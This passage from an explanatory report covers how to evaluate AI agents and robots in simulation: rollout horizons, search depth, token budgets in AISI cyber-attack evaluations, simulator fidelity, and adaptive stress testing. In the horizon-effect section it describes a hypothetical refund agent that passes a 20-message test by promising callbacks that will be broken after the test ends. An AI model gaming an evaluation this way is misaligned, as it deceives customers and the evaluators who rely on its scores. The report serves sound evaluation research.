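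In experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with tasks 1,000 steps long, the robot's controller was trained on data from a learned simulator. Gradually lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps worked best, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still reasonably accurate but gave worse training, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. These results apply to training, and an evaluator who wants to know whether the robot falls over at step 300 may need longer rollouts.

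OpenAI's deployment simulation resembles a branched rollout of length one, since it regenerates a single reply to each recorded prefix. The online shop could look a little further ahead by taking real cases in which a customer already has two parcels and running the new refund agent for the next five steps. The test would then reach the second refund without simulating the late delivery, the first return and everything else that led up to it.

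The weakness is that the old agent produced the recorded situations. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that branched rollouts resemble long real ones when the old and new behaviour are similar and the simulator is close to reality. If the new agent sends replacements far more often, the first condition fails. The evaluator can still learn what the agent does with customers who have two parcels, but not how many such customers there will be.

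The right horizon can also vary within one test. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses a horizon for each situation based on the errors the model accumulates around it, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts its rollouts to where it estimates the model is reliable. For the shop, this could mean running routine returns to the end but stopping as soon as the agent asks for something no recording covers.

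### What an extra move is worth in chess

Chess programs have an exact simulator, the rules of the game, so looking further ahead adds no simulator error. The cost is computing time, and people have measured what it buys by making a program play against a copy of itself that looks one ply further ahead. (A ply is one move by one player.)

In 1982, Ken Thompson measured how much Belle, then the world computer chess champion, improved when it searched deeper, and found a gain of 246 Elo points per ply. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76 per cent. Later experiments at fixed depths found gains of between 195 and 232 points per ply, and most showed no clear decline up to nine plies. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) contrasted this steady gain with Othello and checkers, where each extra ply helped less than the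 one before.

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, noted that these experiments had far too few games to reveal a decline. Belle played only 20 per match. A score of 75 per cent over 20 games has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 60 or 90. Heinz had the program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games, including at least 1,050 for each pair of neighbouring depths from 5 to 12 plies. As both sides looked further ahead, the deeper one won less often and drew more, while its share of losses stayed about the same. The decline was statistically significant at the 95 per cent level. *The New Chess World Champion*, written about 18 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, describes a similar trend for speed. Experts had once estimated that each doubling of speed added about 50 Elo points, but by the time of writing their estimate was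 closer to 30.

Extending a search can keep changing its result long after the changes have stopped mattering much. Heinz describes an experiment in which Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn ran the chess program Crafty on 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. Between depths 9 and 14, each extra ply still changed the preferred move in about 15 to 17 per cent of positions. An evaluator who keeps extending a search until its result stops changing may therefore wait for a very long time and gain little. Guid and Bratko compared three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that how fast the returns shrink depends on the value of the position and the quality of the program's evaluation function.

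### The horizon effect

Searching to a fixed depth can mislead a program even when it looks quite far ahead. Hans Berliner, a chess champion and computer scientist, described this problem in 1973 and named it the horizon effect. Suppose a chess program is bound to lose a bishop within its search depth. By giving up a pawn, it can force a reply that delays the capture until just after the search stops. The search then counts only the loss of the pawn, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well.

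The same thing can happen when developers choose between agents by their score after a fixed number of messages. Suppose a test of the refund agent counts complaints that are still unresolved after 20 messages. A version that promises every angry customer a call next week will do well, because the test ends before the promises are broken. Raising the limit to 30 messages may only favour a version that delays longer.

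Shannon's advice to stop only in quiet positions is a better remedy. For the refund agent, a quiet position might be one with no parcel in transit, no open return period and no outstanding promise. Rollouts would then vary in length, and the evaluator would need a generous upper limit for those that never reach a quiet position.

Some rollouts are too long to finish. Gerald Tesauro and Gregory Galperin's 1996 backgammon program chose a move by simulating many games from each candidate position, but playing every game to the end with a large neural network took too long. They stopped each game after a few moves and used the network's estimate of who would win. These truncated rollouts were at least ten times faster than full ones and still removed most of the network's errors. They were faster because each simulation was shorter and because the program needed fewer simulations, since an estimate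 after a few dice rolls varies less than the result of a whole game.

Evaluators can truncate a test in the same way by adding an estimate of the failures still to come. In the earlier example with *e* = 0.001, suppose a model trained on past cases can estimate the later failures to within 20 per cent of their true number. The missed part of the error falls from 0.5 × 0.98ᴴ to 0.1 × 0.98ᴴ. The best horizon falls from 114 steps to about 35, and the total bound from 0.16 to about 0.08. But if the new agent fails in ways that past cases don't contain, the estimate may be off by much more than 20 per cent.

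### When deeper search makes worse decisions

Around 1980, Dana Nau proved that in some games, looking further ahead makes a program's decisions worse, even when it has exact rules and unlimited time. The cause, which Judea Pearl later analysed, is the way minimax search combines imperfect scores.

A simplified version of their model shows how. Every position has two possible moves and is either won or lost for the player about to move. It is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose the static score is wrong in 5 per cent of positions, with independent errors, and is no more accurate late in the game than early.

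When each position has two possible moves, a search one ply deep recognises a lost position only if it correctly scores both resulting positions as wins for the opponent. If each score has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the error rate for lost positions is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent. For won positions it falls to about 3.7 per cent, because one correctly scored winning move is usually enough. But winning and losing alternate from ply to ply, and over two plies the overall error rate increases. If 61.8 per cent of positions are wins at every level (the share that stays constant from one level to the next), the overall error rate grows from 5 per cent with no search to about 7 per cent at two plies, 11 at four and 15 at six.

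Searching deeper usually doesn't make play worse in real games, because they break the model's assumptions. A player who is a queen ahead will still be ahead in most continuations, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. Nau found that the problem disappeared in games where each move changed the value only a little. Static scores also tend to be more accurate near the end of a game, and some lines end early in checkmate, so their value is known exactly. Pearl showed that a modest number of these early endings can be enough to make deeper search helpful again.

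Searches for failures in AI systems can't always use these workarounds. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless trajectory in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A search that examines ten continuations has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, but a deeper search that examines 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. This problem doesn't arise if a program can check for the failure exactly, as it can for the double refund.

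### Budgets for long agent tasks

For agents, the horizon is often a budget, a limit on steps, time or tokens after which the software ends the run. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show that evaluators who set a small budget can underestimate a model. In "The Last Ones", models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at ten million would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

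AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports results with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the network "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI expected larger budgets to improve these results. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them, so longer runs would not have shown how the attacks would fare against real defenders.

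Large budgets also matter for shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average.

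The budget even affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its main trend, because without a limit the newest models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. A small fixed budget can be useful for comparing models over time, but it doesn't show the most a model can do.

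Outside cybersecurity, the gains vary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual token budgets with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised success rates by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical test, increasing it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens made almost no difference.

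To decide whether a curve is still rising, the researchers calculated

*g* = [ *y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2) ] / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the success rate at a given budget, and *g* is the gain per tenfold increase. They treated anything below 1 percentage point as a plateau. This measure corrects a misleading impression on TerminalBench, a set of programming tasks, where raising the usual limit of 7.3 million tokens to 10 million added only 1.3 points. The budget had grown by a factor of just 1.4, and at that rate a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. All six models were still improving at the limit.

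A plateau can have more than one cause. On "The Last Ones", both the oldest and the newest model levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

These curves also can't fall, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's answers was correct, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct answer suits many safety questions, because a double refund has happened even if the agent apologises afterwards, and an attacker can often tell which attempt worked. It is less suitable for predicting how useful a model will be to someone who can't tell which answer is right.

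### Signs that a horizon is too short or too long

The horizon is probably too short if many rollouts reach the limit before the task is over. Another sign is that failures are still appearing late in the run. To check, the evaluator can continue a random sample of the rollouts to twice the length and apply the same plateau calculation to the failure rate. If the longer runs also reverse the ranking of two versions of the agent, the original horizon was too short even for comparing them.

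Several checks on the simulator can show that the horizon is too long. The shop can run its old agent in the simulator and compare the results with its records, step by step. If the share of refunded orders matches the records up to step 40 and then diverges, later results deserve little trust. Two independently built simulators that agree early and disagree later point to the same problem. Reading the late failures can also reveal it, if they depend on an impossible event such as the same parcel arriving twice.

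AISI and Irregular suggest tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that won't succeed. Stopping where it is lowest is economical for someone who wants many successes, but may be too early for someone who wants to know whether a dangerous attack is possible, since a rich attacker can afford to continue.

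With enough recordings, the evaluator can test several horizons and choose the best. Jiang and colleagues split their data into three parts, used two to make plans with each candidate horizon, and scored those plans on the third. They repeated this until each part had been used for scoring. The horizon chosen this way did nearly as well as the best fixed one for every amount of data they tried. They warn that a small held-out part can make short-sighted plans look better than they are, so the shop should set aside many cases that ran for a long time.

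## How much detail a simulation needs and how to check it

Adding detail makes a simulator slower and more expensive, and it improves the answer only if the detail can change whether the failure event happens. In the online shop, a double refund depends on how often missing parcels turn up late, whether customers return them, and whether the payment software links the replacement to the original order. The courier's name and the customer's typing errors probably make no difference. If the shop were counting requests that the agent misunderstands, typing errors would matter and the payment software wouldn't. A simulator's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the aspects of reality that affect the result, so judging it requires first specifying the result.

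### Changing one detail at a time

An evaluator can check such guesses by varying one element at a time and seeing whether the result changes, as in the headphone market. Suppose the shop isn't sure what share of missing parcels turn up. It runs 2,000 rollouts assuming 5 per cent and another 2,000 assuming 50 per cent, and finds 3 double refunds in the first set and 30 in the second. The difference is nearly five standard errors, so the shop should look up the real share in its records before trusting any estimate.

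Next, it removes the typing errors from the customers' messages, and the number of failures falls from 30 to 27. The typing errors could still matter, because the difference of 0.15 percentage points has a standard error of 0.38. The true effect could be as large as 0.9 points, more than half the failure rate. The comparison is more precise if both sets use the same customers, orders and delivery dates. If only 9 of the 2,000 pairs then come out differently (six failures disappear and three appear), the standard error falls to 0.15 points.

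It also helps to know how much the result varies between identical runs. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, measured this for a customer-service agent at the digital bank Nubank. Six runs of one configuration gave failure scores with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Switching between three levels of numerical precision in the agent's language model changed the score by 0.8 to 4.1 points, which could be chance. Letting the model reason before it answered changed the score by about 11 points, because the model then fetched a record it needed in 94 per cent of cases instead of 16 per cent. They varied the agent, but the same method applies to varying the simulator.

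Some details matter only in combination. If every simulated customer leaves after the first refund, changing the share of late parcels will have no effect, and the shop may wrongly conclude that it can ignore late parcels. An unchanged result can also mean that the simulator fails to respond to a change that would matter in reality. To rule that out, the evaluator needs some real outcomes for comparison.

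### Simulated driving

A complete driving simulator generates what the car's cameras and other sensors would record, moves the other road users, and calculates how the car responds to steering and braking. Waymo's simulator can reproduce raindrops on the sensors and the glare of a setting sun, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Those details matter much more in a test of whether the car notices a pedestrian than in a test of whether it leaves enough room for one it has already seen.

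The value of realistic road users also depends on what the test measures. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared simulations in which other road users follow a fixed path with ones that take more compute, in which they react to the car. In scenes with long vehicles, the two kinds of simulation gave results with a correlation of 0.79 for how far the car's path departs from a reference path. The correlation was only about 0.43 for near-collisions at intersections, with less than a second to impact, probably because a near-collision often depends on whether the other driver brakes.

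Greater detail also takes more computing, which limits how much a developer can simulate. Waymo (2026) describes a variant of its Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates driving scenes, that can produce longer scenes with far less computing. Waymo says that realism remains high, but a developer would still need to check that the variant gives the same failure rates as the original model.

Developers can compare simulated driving with real driving in several ways. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes a simulated world that the company bases on data from its cars and compares with that data. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo (2022) puts its software into simulated conflicts, some reconstructed from fatal crashes, and compares the software's performance with that of NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver. Waymo then compares the results with those of earlier software and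 of its other tests.

Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, argues that matching overall statistics, such as the frequency of hard braking, is not enough, because a simulator with too much hard braking at intersections and too little on motorways could still get the total right. Waabi instead recreates individual real drives and measures how far the vehicle's simulated path differs from its real one. It uses snippets of about 20 seconds because no simulator can reproduce complex interactions for long, according to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*. Waabi claims 99.7 per cent accuracy. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, explains that when a lorry drives 30 metres in a second, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres.

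This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure agreement on failures. A difference of ten centimetres doesn't matter on an empty road but can determine whether two vehicles touch. The rate at which the paired runs agree about near-collisions would be more informative, though ordinary drives contain few near-collisions.

Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes a broader objection from the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo replied by citing its crash record, but that record is only indirect evidence about the simulator because Waymo also tests its cars in other ways.

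### What regulators require of a simulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also support their case with track tests and real-world trials, and continue to monitor the vehicles after release. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley notes that the draft rules rely on this kind of safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics. A manufacturer therefore can't qualify just by reaching a set score in a simulator.

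The forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185, on vehicle approval, and a Global Technical Regulation. At the time, UN News expected the new framework to enter into force in about a month. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed that June, which would make manufacturers document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. This is sensible because a simulator that gives good evidence about one failure can be useless for another. Guidance on applying the rules, including how to assess a simulation's credibility, was still in draft in September 2026, when a UN working party received a revised version.

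The European Union, which supports the UN rules, already had its own rules for fully automated vehicles. Those rules, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a credibility assessment of any virtual tools a manufacturer uses to validate its driving system.

### Robots in generated video

Robot developers have recently begun to test in learned simulators, called world models. A world model is usually a video model that takes the robot's next movements and an image of the scene, and generates what the robot's cameras would see. The robot's policy, the program that chooses its movements, then acts on the generated images. Developers don't have to program the physics of a cloth or a zipped pouch, but the video may show things that couldn't happen.

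*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared how robot policies performed in generated video and on real robots. The team generated the video with a version of the video model Veo that they had trained further on robot data. They ran eight policies for a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, for eight seconds each, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The success rates in simulation ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones.

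The team measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs, or zero if there are none. It then averages the results over all policies. If three policies really succeed 60, 50 and 20 per cent of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the result is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Swapping two policies with nearly equal success rates therefore adds little to the score.

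The team also changed one element of the scene at a time. They edited images to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then built the same scenes in reality. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. This ranking helps in deciding what to simulate in detail, at least for that policy.

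The simulator sometimes made objects appear from nowhere and had trouble with contact between the robot and small objects. Eight-second runs are also too short to show failures that build up over minutes.

### Correct rankings and correct rates

A simulator that halves every success rate still ranks policies correctly, so it is adequate for choosing between two versions but not for deciding whether either is good enough to release. Other simulators track success rates fairly well overall but get the most important comparison wrong.

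For example, *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies of very different ability in a standard physics-based simulator and in two learned ones. The first learned simulator was a publicly released video model adapted to the tasks. Its success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with those in the physics-based simulator, mainly because it separated good policies from bad ones. But it underestimated the three best policies by 12.0 to 18.3 percentage points. Their success rates were 79, 82 and 85 per cent in the physics-based simulator and about 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 per cent in the learned one, which therefore ranked the best policy below the other two. The second learned simulator, PrimeSim itself, ranked all eight correctly and was never off by more than 7 points.

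Simulators can overestimate or underestimate success, so there is no standard correction. The Veo simulator made tasks look harder than they were, whereas in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than on real robots. In *DreamTrue* (2026), a baseline simulator often showed a robot completing a task when its grasp had failed in reality. A line fitted to that simulator's predictions was 0.919 times the true success rate plus 0.087, so a policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed about 18 per cent of the time. The simulator overestimates the worst policies most, which is dangerous in a safety test.

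Many of the published correlations are based on only a few policies. *BWM* (2026) reports values from 0.48 to 0.99 for six learned simulators, each tested on the same five policies. With five policies, a difference as small as that between 0.978 and 0.986 means nothing. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 with real results for six policies. However, the simulator only replayed movements that each policy had already chosen, so the test couldn't show whether a policy would act differently when it saw generated images.

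A simulator may predict a policy's success rate correctly but misrepresent how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies failed in seven learned simulators with how they failed in physics-based simulators and on a humanoid robot. For example, a robot that dropped a cloth in reality might reach for the basket instead in the generated video. A developer who saw only the video would try to improve the robot's planning when the problem was its grip. On a set of two-armed tasks, the learned simulators' average errors in the frequency of planning and execution failures ranged from 16 to 34 percentage points.

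The researchers also looked for small changes, such as moving a basket, that made a policy's success rate collapse in the physics-based simulator. In the two-armed tasks, the learned simulators understated the drop 95.2 per cent of the time. This is a serious problem for sensitivity checks, because an evaluator could move the basket in a learned simulator, see little effect and wrongly conclude that its position didn't matter.

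### A bank's customer-service agent

The Nubank study is one of the few to compare results from simulated customers with live results. Nubank used Snowglobe, a commercial simulator that uses language models to simulate both the customers and the tools' responses. Two of the study's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

Alcobaça and colleagues first tested the simulator on four versions of a card-delivery agent that Nubank had already released. For each version, a language model graded 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations on five kinds of failure, such as not checking a customer's details. The researchers also built a simpler simulator by prompting a strong language model directly. The table gives the average failure rate across the five kinds of failure.

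| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Plainer simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The plainer simulator rated the best version worst, so a team relying on it might have rejected that version. Even Snowglobe predicted the size of changes poorly. From version 1 to version 2, the failure rate rose by 22.5 percentage points in Snowglobe but by only 2.9 with real customers.

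The researchers describe the 0.74 correlation between Snowglobe and reality as high, but four versions are too few to establish much. A simulator that ordered the versions at random would do at least this well one time in six.

The simulated conversations didn't look very real. Simulated customers wrote a median of 111 words, compared with 19 for real ones, and Nubank's experts correctly classified 77 of 100 conversations as real or simulated. The simulator still identified the best and worst versions, which suggests that this lack of realism had little effect on the ranking.

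Nubank then used the simulator to develop a broader card-management agent. The simulator rated three of four revisions worse than the starting version. The other reduced unnecessary transfers to staff from 22.4 to 16.0 per cent in simulation. Nubank then ran a live trial that randomly gave customers either the new agent or the old card-delivery agent. With the new agent, the share of cases resolved without staff was 4.9 percentage points higher, and a customer-satisfaction score was 36.69 points higher. The trial doesn't confirm the predicted reduction in transfers, because it compared the new agent with the older product rather than the starting version. The study also doesn't show whether the simulator rejected a good revision, because it reports no live results for the three rejected ones.

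In a second round, Nubank tried 29 configurations of four publicly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In these simulations, the team found failed tool calls and a server set-up that couldn't interpret the model's tool calls. The Qwen3.5 model that Nubank eventually chose failed a check on retrieving information 35.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for the existing model. The team reduced these failures by revising the model's instructions. In the live trial that followed, the share of cases resolved without staff was 8.82 percentage points higher with the new model, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

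Because the simulator invented the tools' responses, the screening didn't test the bank's own software, its delays, or the lasting effects of an action. Snowglobe keeps no database and relies on a language model to keep its answers consistent with earlier ones. This would be enough to find out whether the refund agent asks for the right order number, but not whether a second refund goes through.

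### Combining cheap and detailed runs

Suppose the shop has a cheap simulator, in which a language model plays everything, and a detailed one, with the real payment software and people playing customers. Many cheap runs give a precise but possibly wrong answer, while a few detailed runs give an imprecise one that is right on average. A statistical method called a control variate combines the two. The shop runs *n* situations in both simulators and another *k* situations in the cheap one only. If *F* is the result of a detailed run and *G* the result of a cheap one (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the estimated failure rate is

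mean of *F* − β × (mean of *G* in the *n* shared situations − mean of *G* in the *k* others).

For example, the shop runs 100 situations in both simulators. The detailed one shows 12 failures, and the simple one shows the same 12 plus 3 more. In 10,000 further situations, the simple simulator's failure rate is 10 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the first 100. Those 100 were probably harder than usual by chance, so the estimate of the detailed simulator's failure rate should be lower than 12 per cent. The best β is about 0.8, which gives 12 − 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 8 per cent.

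The cheap simulator doesn't have to be right on average. If it adds five percentage points to the failure rate in the shared situations and in the others, the two errors cancel in the subtraction. What matters is its correlation with the detailed simulator from one situation to the next, ρ. Luo and colleagues show that with the best β, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*F*)/*n* × ( 1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*) ).

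With a correlation of 0.9 and almost unlimited low-detail runs, the last factor is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The variance falls to 19 per cent of what it would be with the detailed runs alone, so matching it without the low-detail runs would take about 1/0.19, or 5.3, times as many detailed runs. With a correlation of 0.5, it would take only about 1.3 times as many.

Luo and colleagues tried this with 138 real drives through intersections, which they also reconstructed in a simulator, and 781 additional simulated drives. Their estimate of the average distance to the nearest vehicle was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, so the main limit on precision was the number of simulated drives. Even a perfect simulator could not have made the estimate more precise than one from 919 real drives, because there were only 919 situations in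 total.

The method helped very little with a four-legged robot whose simulated and real errors had a correlation of 0.07. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the robot's commands, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 real trials would then be as informative as 200. But training the model had used another 50 real trials, so the net saving was only five trials.

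Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested robot arms with a related method that in effect fixes β at 1 (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). It reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent, though they also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

The high correlations in the world-model studies don't imply a large saving here. They are correlations between average success rates across policies, whereas a control variate needs the two simulators' results to correlate across individual situations for a single policy. A high correlation of this kind is especially hard to achieve for rare failures. If both simulators have the same low failure rate, ρ is roughly the share of failures they have in common, so a correlation of 0.9 requires about nine in ten failures to occur in the same situations in both.

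The shared situations and the others must also be drawn at random from the same real business. Luo and colleagues warn that developers often collect interesting or dangerous cases instead. They also warn that their own method estimates only averages, not the worst outcomes.

### When the new system behaves differently

Developers can check a simulator only against systems that already exist, and the next system may behave differently. If the shop's old agent hardly ever sent replacements, its records would show little sign of an error in how the simulator handles late parcels, but that error could distort the result for a new agent that sends replacements readily. In *PrimeSim*, the less accurate simulator's errors were largest for the most capable policies, which shows that this concern is realistic.

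One precaution is to use more than one model. Developers can design tests around a surrogate, a model that stands in for the vehicle under test. The real vehicle may behave too differently from a single surrogate, so *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines several. This helps if at least one of them resembles the real vehicle, which is not guaranteed.

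The shop can also test for this problem with its old agents. It can tune the simulator without data from the agent that differed most from the others, then check how well the simulator predicts that agent's record. A good result would show that the simulator stayed accurate despite one large change, though the next change might be of another kind. Using the real payment software also helps, because it follows the same rules whichever agent calls it.

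The most direct reply is to run the new system in some paired trials, as Badithela and colleagues do. Their correction compares simulated and real outcomes for that system, so it doesn't depend on the simulator staying as accurate as it was in the past. If the simulator is poor for the new system, the estimate becomes less precise but stays right on average. This works well for common outcomes, such as whether a robot completes its task. But if a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, 300 paired trials have a 97 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the developer won't know whether the simulator gets that failure right.

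## Searching for failures

If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who samples runs at random spends nearly all their effort on runs where nothing goes wrong. A search puts more of that effort into runs that come close to failing.

Suppose a double refund requires five coincidences in a row: the parcel is late, the customer returns the replacement, the first parcel turns up, the customer returns that too, and the agent doesn't connect the two orders. If each has a one-in-ten chance, all five happen in one run in 100,000. A random tester starts from scratch even after a run that produces the first four. A search keeps those four and varies the fifth, so it needs about ten attempts for each coincidence, or 50 in all. This works only if the search scores a run with four coincidences as closer to failure than a run with two.

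*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts such searches with formal verification, which can prove that a failure never occurs but struggles with large and complicated systems. A search can handle much larger systems, but it may miss failures that exist.

### The most likely path to a failure

A search that accepts any failure will often find useless ones. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, and no software could avoid that crash. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues present, therefore looks for the most likely trajectory that ends in a failure.

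The search controls the disturbances, which are the random elements of the environment, such as wind, sensor errors or a pedestrian's movements. If *xₜ* is the disturbance at step *t* and *sₜ* is the situation at that step, the search has to

maximise p(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × p(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × p(*xₘ* | *sₘ*), provided that the run ends in a failure event.

Here p(*xₜ* | *sₜ*) is how likely that disturbance is in that situation, and *m* is the last step before the run ends. Reinforcement learning can solve this problem if the program receives the right rewards:

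- a large bonus *R* if the run ends in a failure event;
- a penalty of −*d* if it ends without one, where *d* measures how far the run was from failing;
- ln p(*xₜ* | *sₜ*) at every earlier step, so that unlikely disturbances cost more than likely ones.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss. Suppose a near miss has a likelihood of one in ten and *d* = 1, which gives a total of −2.3 − 1 = −3.3. A failure with a likelihood of one in a million gets −13.8 plus the bonus. A bonus of 5 would bring the failure's total to only −8.8, still below the near miss, but a bonus of 100 would raise it to 86.2.

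The penalty lets the search compare two runs that both ended safely. For aircraft, *d* can be the distance at their closest approach. For the refund agent, it could be the customer's payment minus the total refunded so far. That amount falls from $80 to zero after the first refund, but it doesn't change when the missing parcel turns up. Counting the coincidences so far would guide the search better.

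Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit for every other failing path. But they warn that the search can settle on a path that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall, in which case the limit doesn't hold. The limit also applies only to each path separately, so ten thousand different failing paths, each with a probability of one in a million, would add up to a 1 per cent chance of failure.

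### What the simulator must offer

The search needs only three functions from the simulator:

- *Initialize* returns the simulator to its starting situation.
- *Step* moves it forward by one step, and reports how likely the disturbance was, whether a failure event occurred and how far away one was.
- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure event or at the horizon.

The search doesn't need access to the internal state of the system under test. Lee and colleagues received the aircraft software as a compiled program that didn't expose its internal state. Their search controlled the disturbances indirectly by giving *Step* a seed, a number that fixes the output of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier situation by restarting and replaying the seeds that led there.

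A language model may answer differently even under the same conditions, so an evaluator who wants to return to an earlier point in a conversation should save the text and the state of the tools rather than rely on random seeds.

### Monte Carlo tree search in four steps

Lee and colleagues solved the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. At each situation in its tree, the search chooses the option with the highest value of

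average score + *c* × √( ln *N* / *n* ),

where *N* is how often the search has been in this situation, *n* is how often it has tried this option, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours options that have done well, and the second favours those it has rarely tried.

Suppose the refund agent has just sent a replacement. Each run scores 1 for a double refund, 0.5 for a single one and 0 for none, and to keep the example short, the score leaves out likelihood. After ten runs, with *c* = 1, the options look like this:

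| Customer's next step | Runs | Average score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves satisfied | 3 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Returns the replacement | 4 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| Asks for a discount | 3 | 0.17 | 1.04 |

The next run goes through the four steps that Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, name:

1. Selection: the search follows the option with the highest value, so the customer returns the replacement.
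2. Expansion: it adds a continuation that it hasn't tried before, in which the missing parcel arrives the next day.
3. Rollout: it plays the rest of the run with random choices. The customer happens to return the second parcel and the agent refunds it, so the run scores 1.
4. Backpropagation: it updates the averages along the path. Returning the replacement now has an average of 0.6 over five runs.

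For now, the search will concentrate on customers who return the replacement. If the average for that option stays at 0.6 for five more runs, the option's value will drop just below that of asking for a discount, and the search will try the discount again.

In practice there are far more than three options, since a customer could write almost anything. If the search tried a new option every time, it would never learn which ones were good. Lee and colleagues therefore let it add an option only while the number of options is below *kNᵃ*, where *N* is the number of visits to the situation, *k* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.85. After 100 visits, this allows about 25 options, so the search has tried each one about four times on average.

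With unlimited runs, this kind of search approaches the best path. With a few thousand, it may miss it.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

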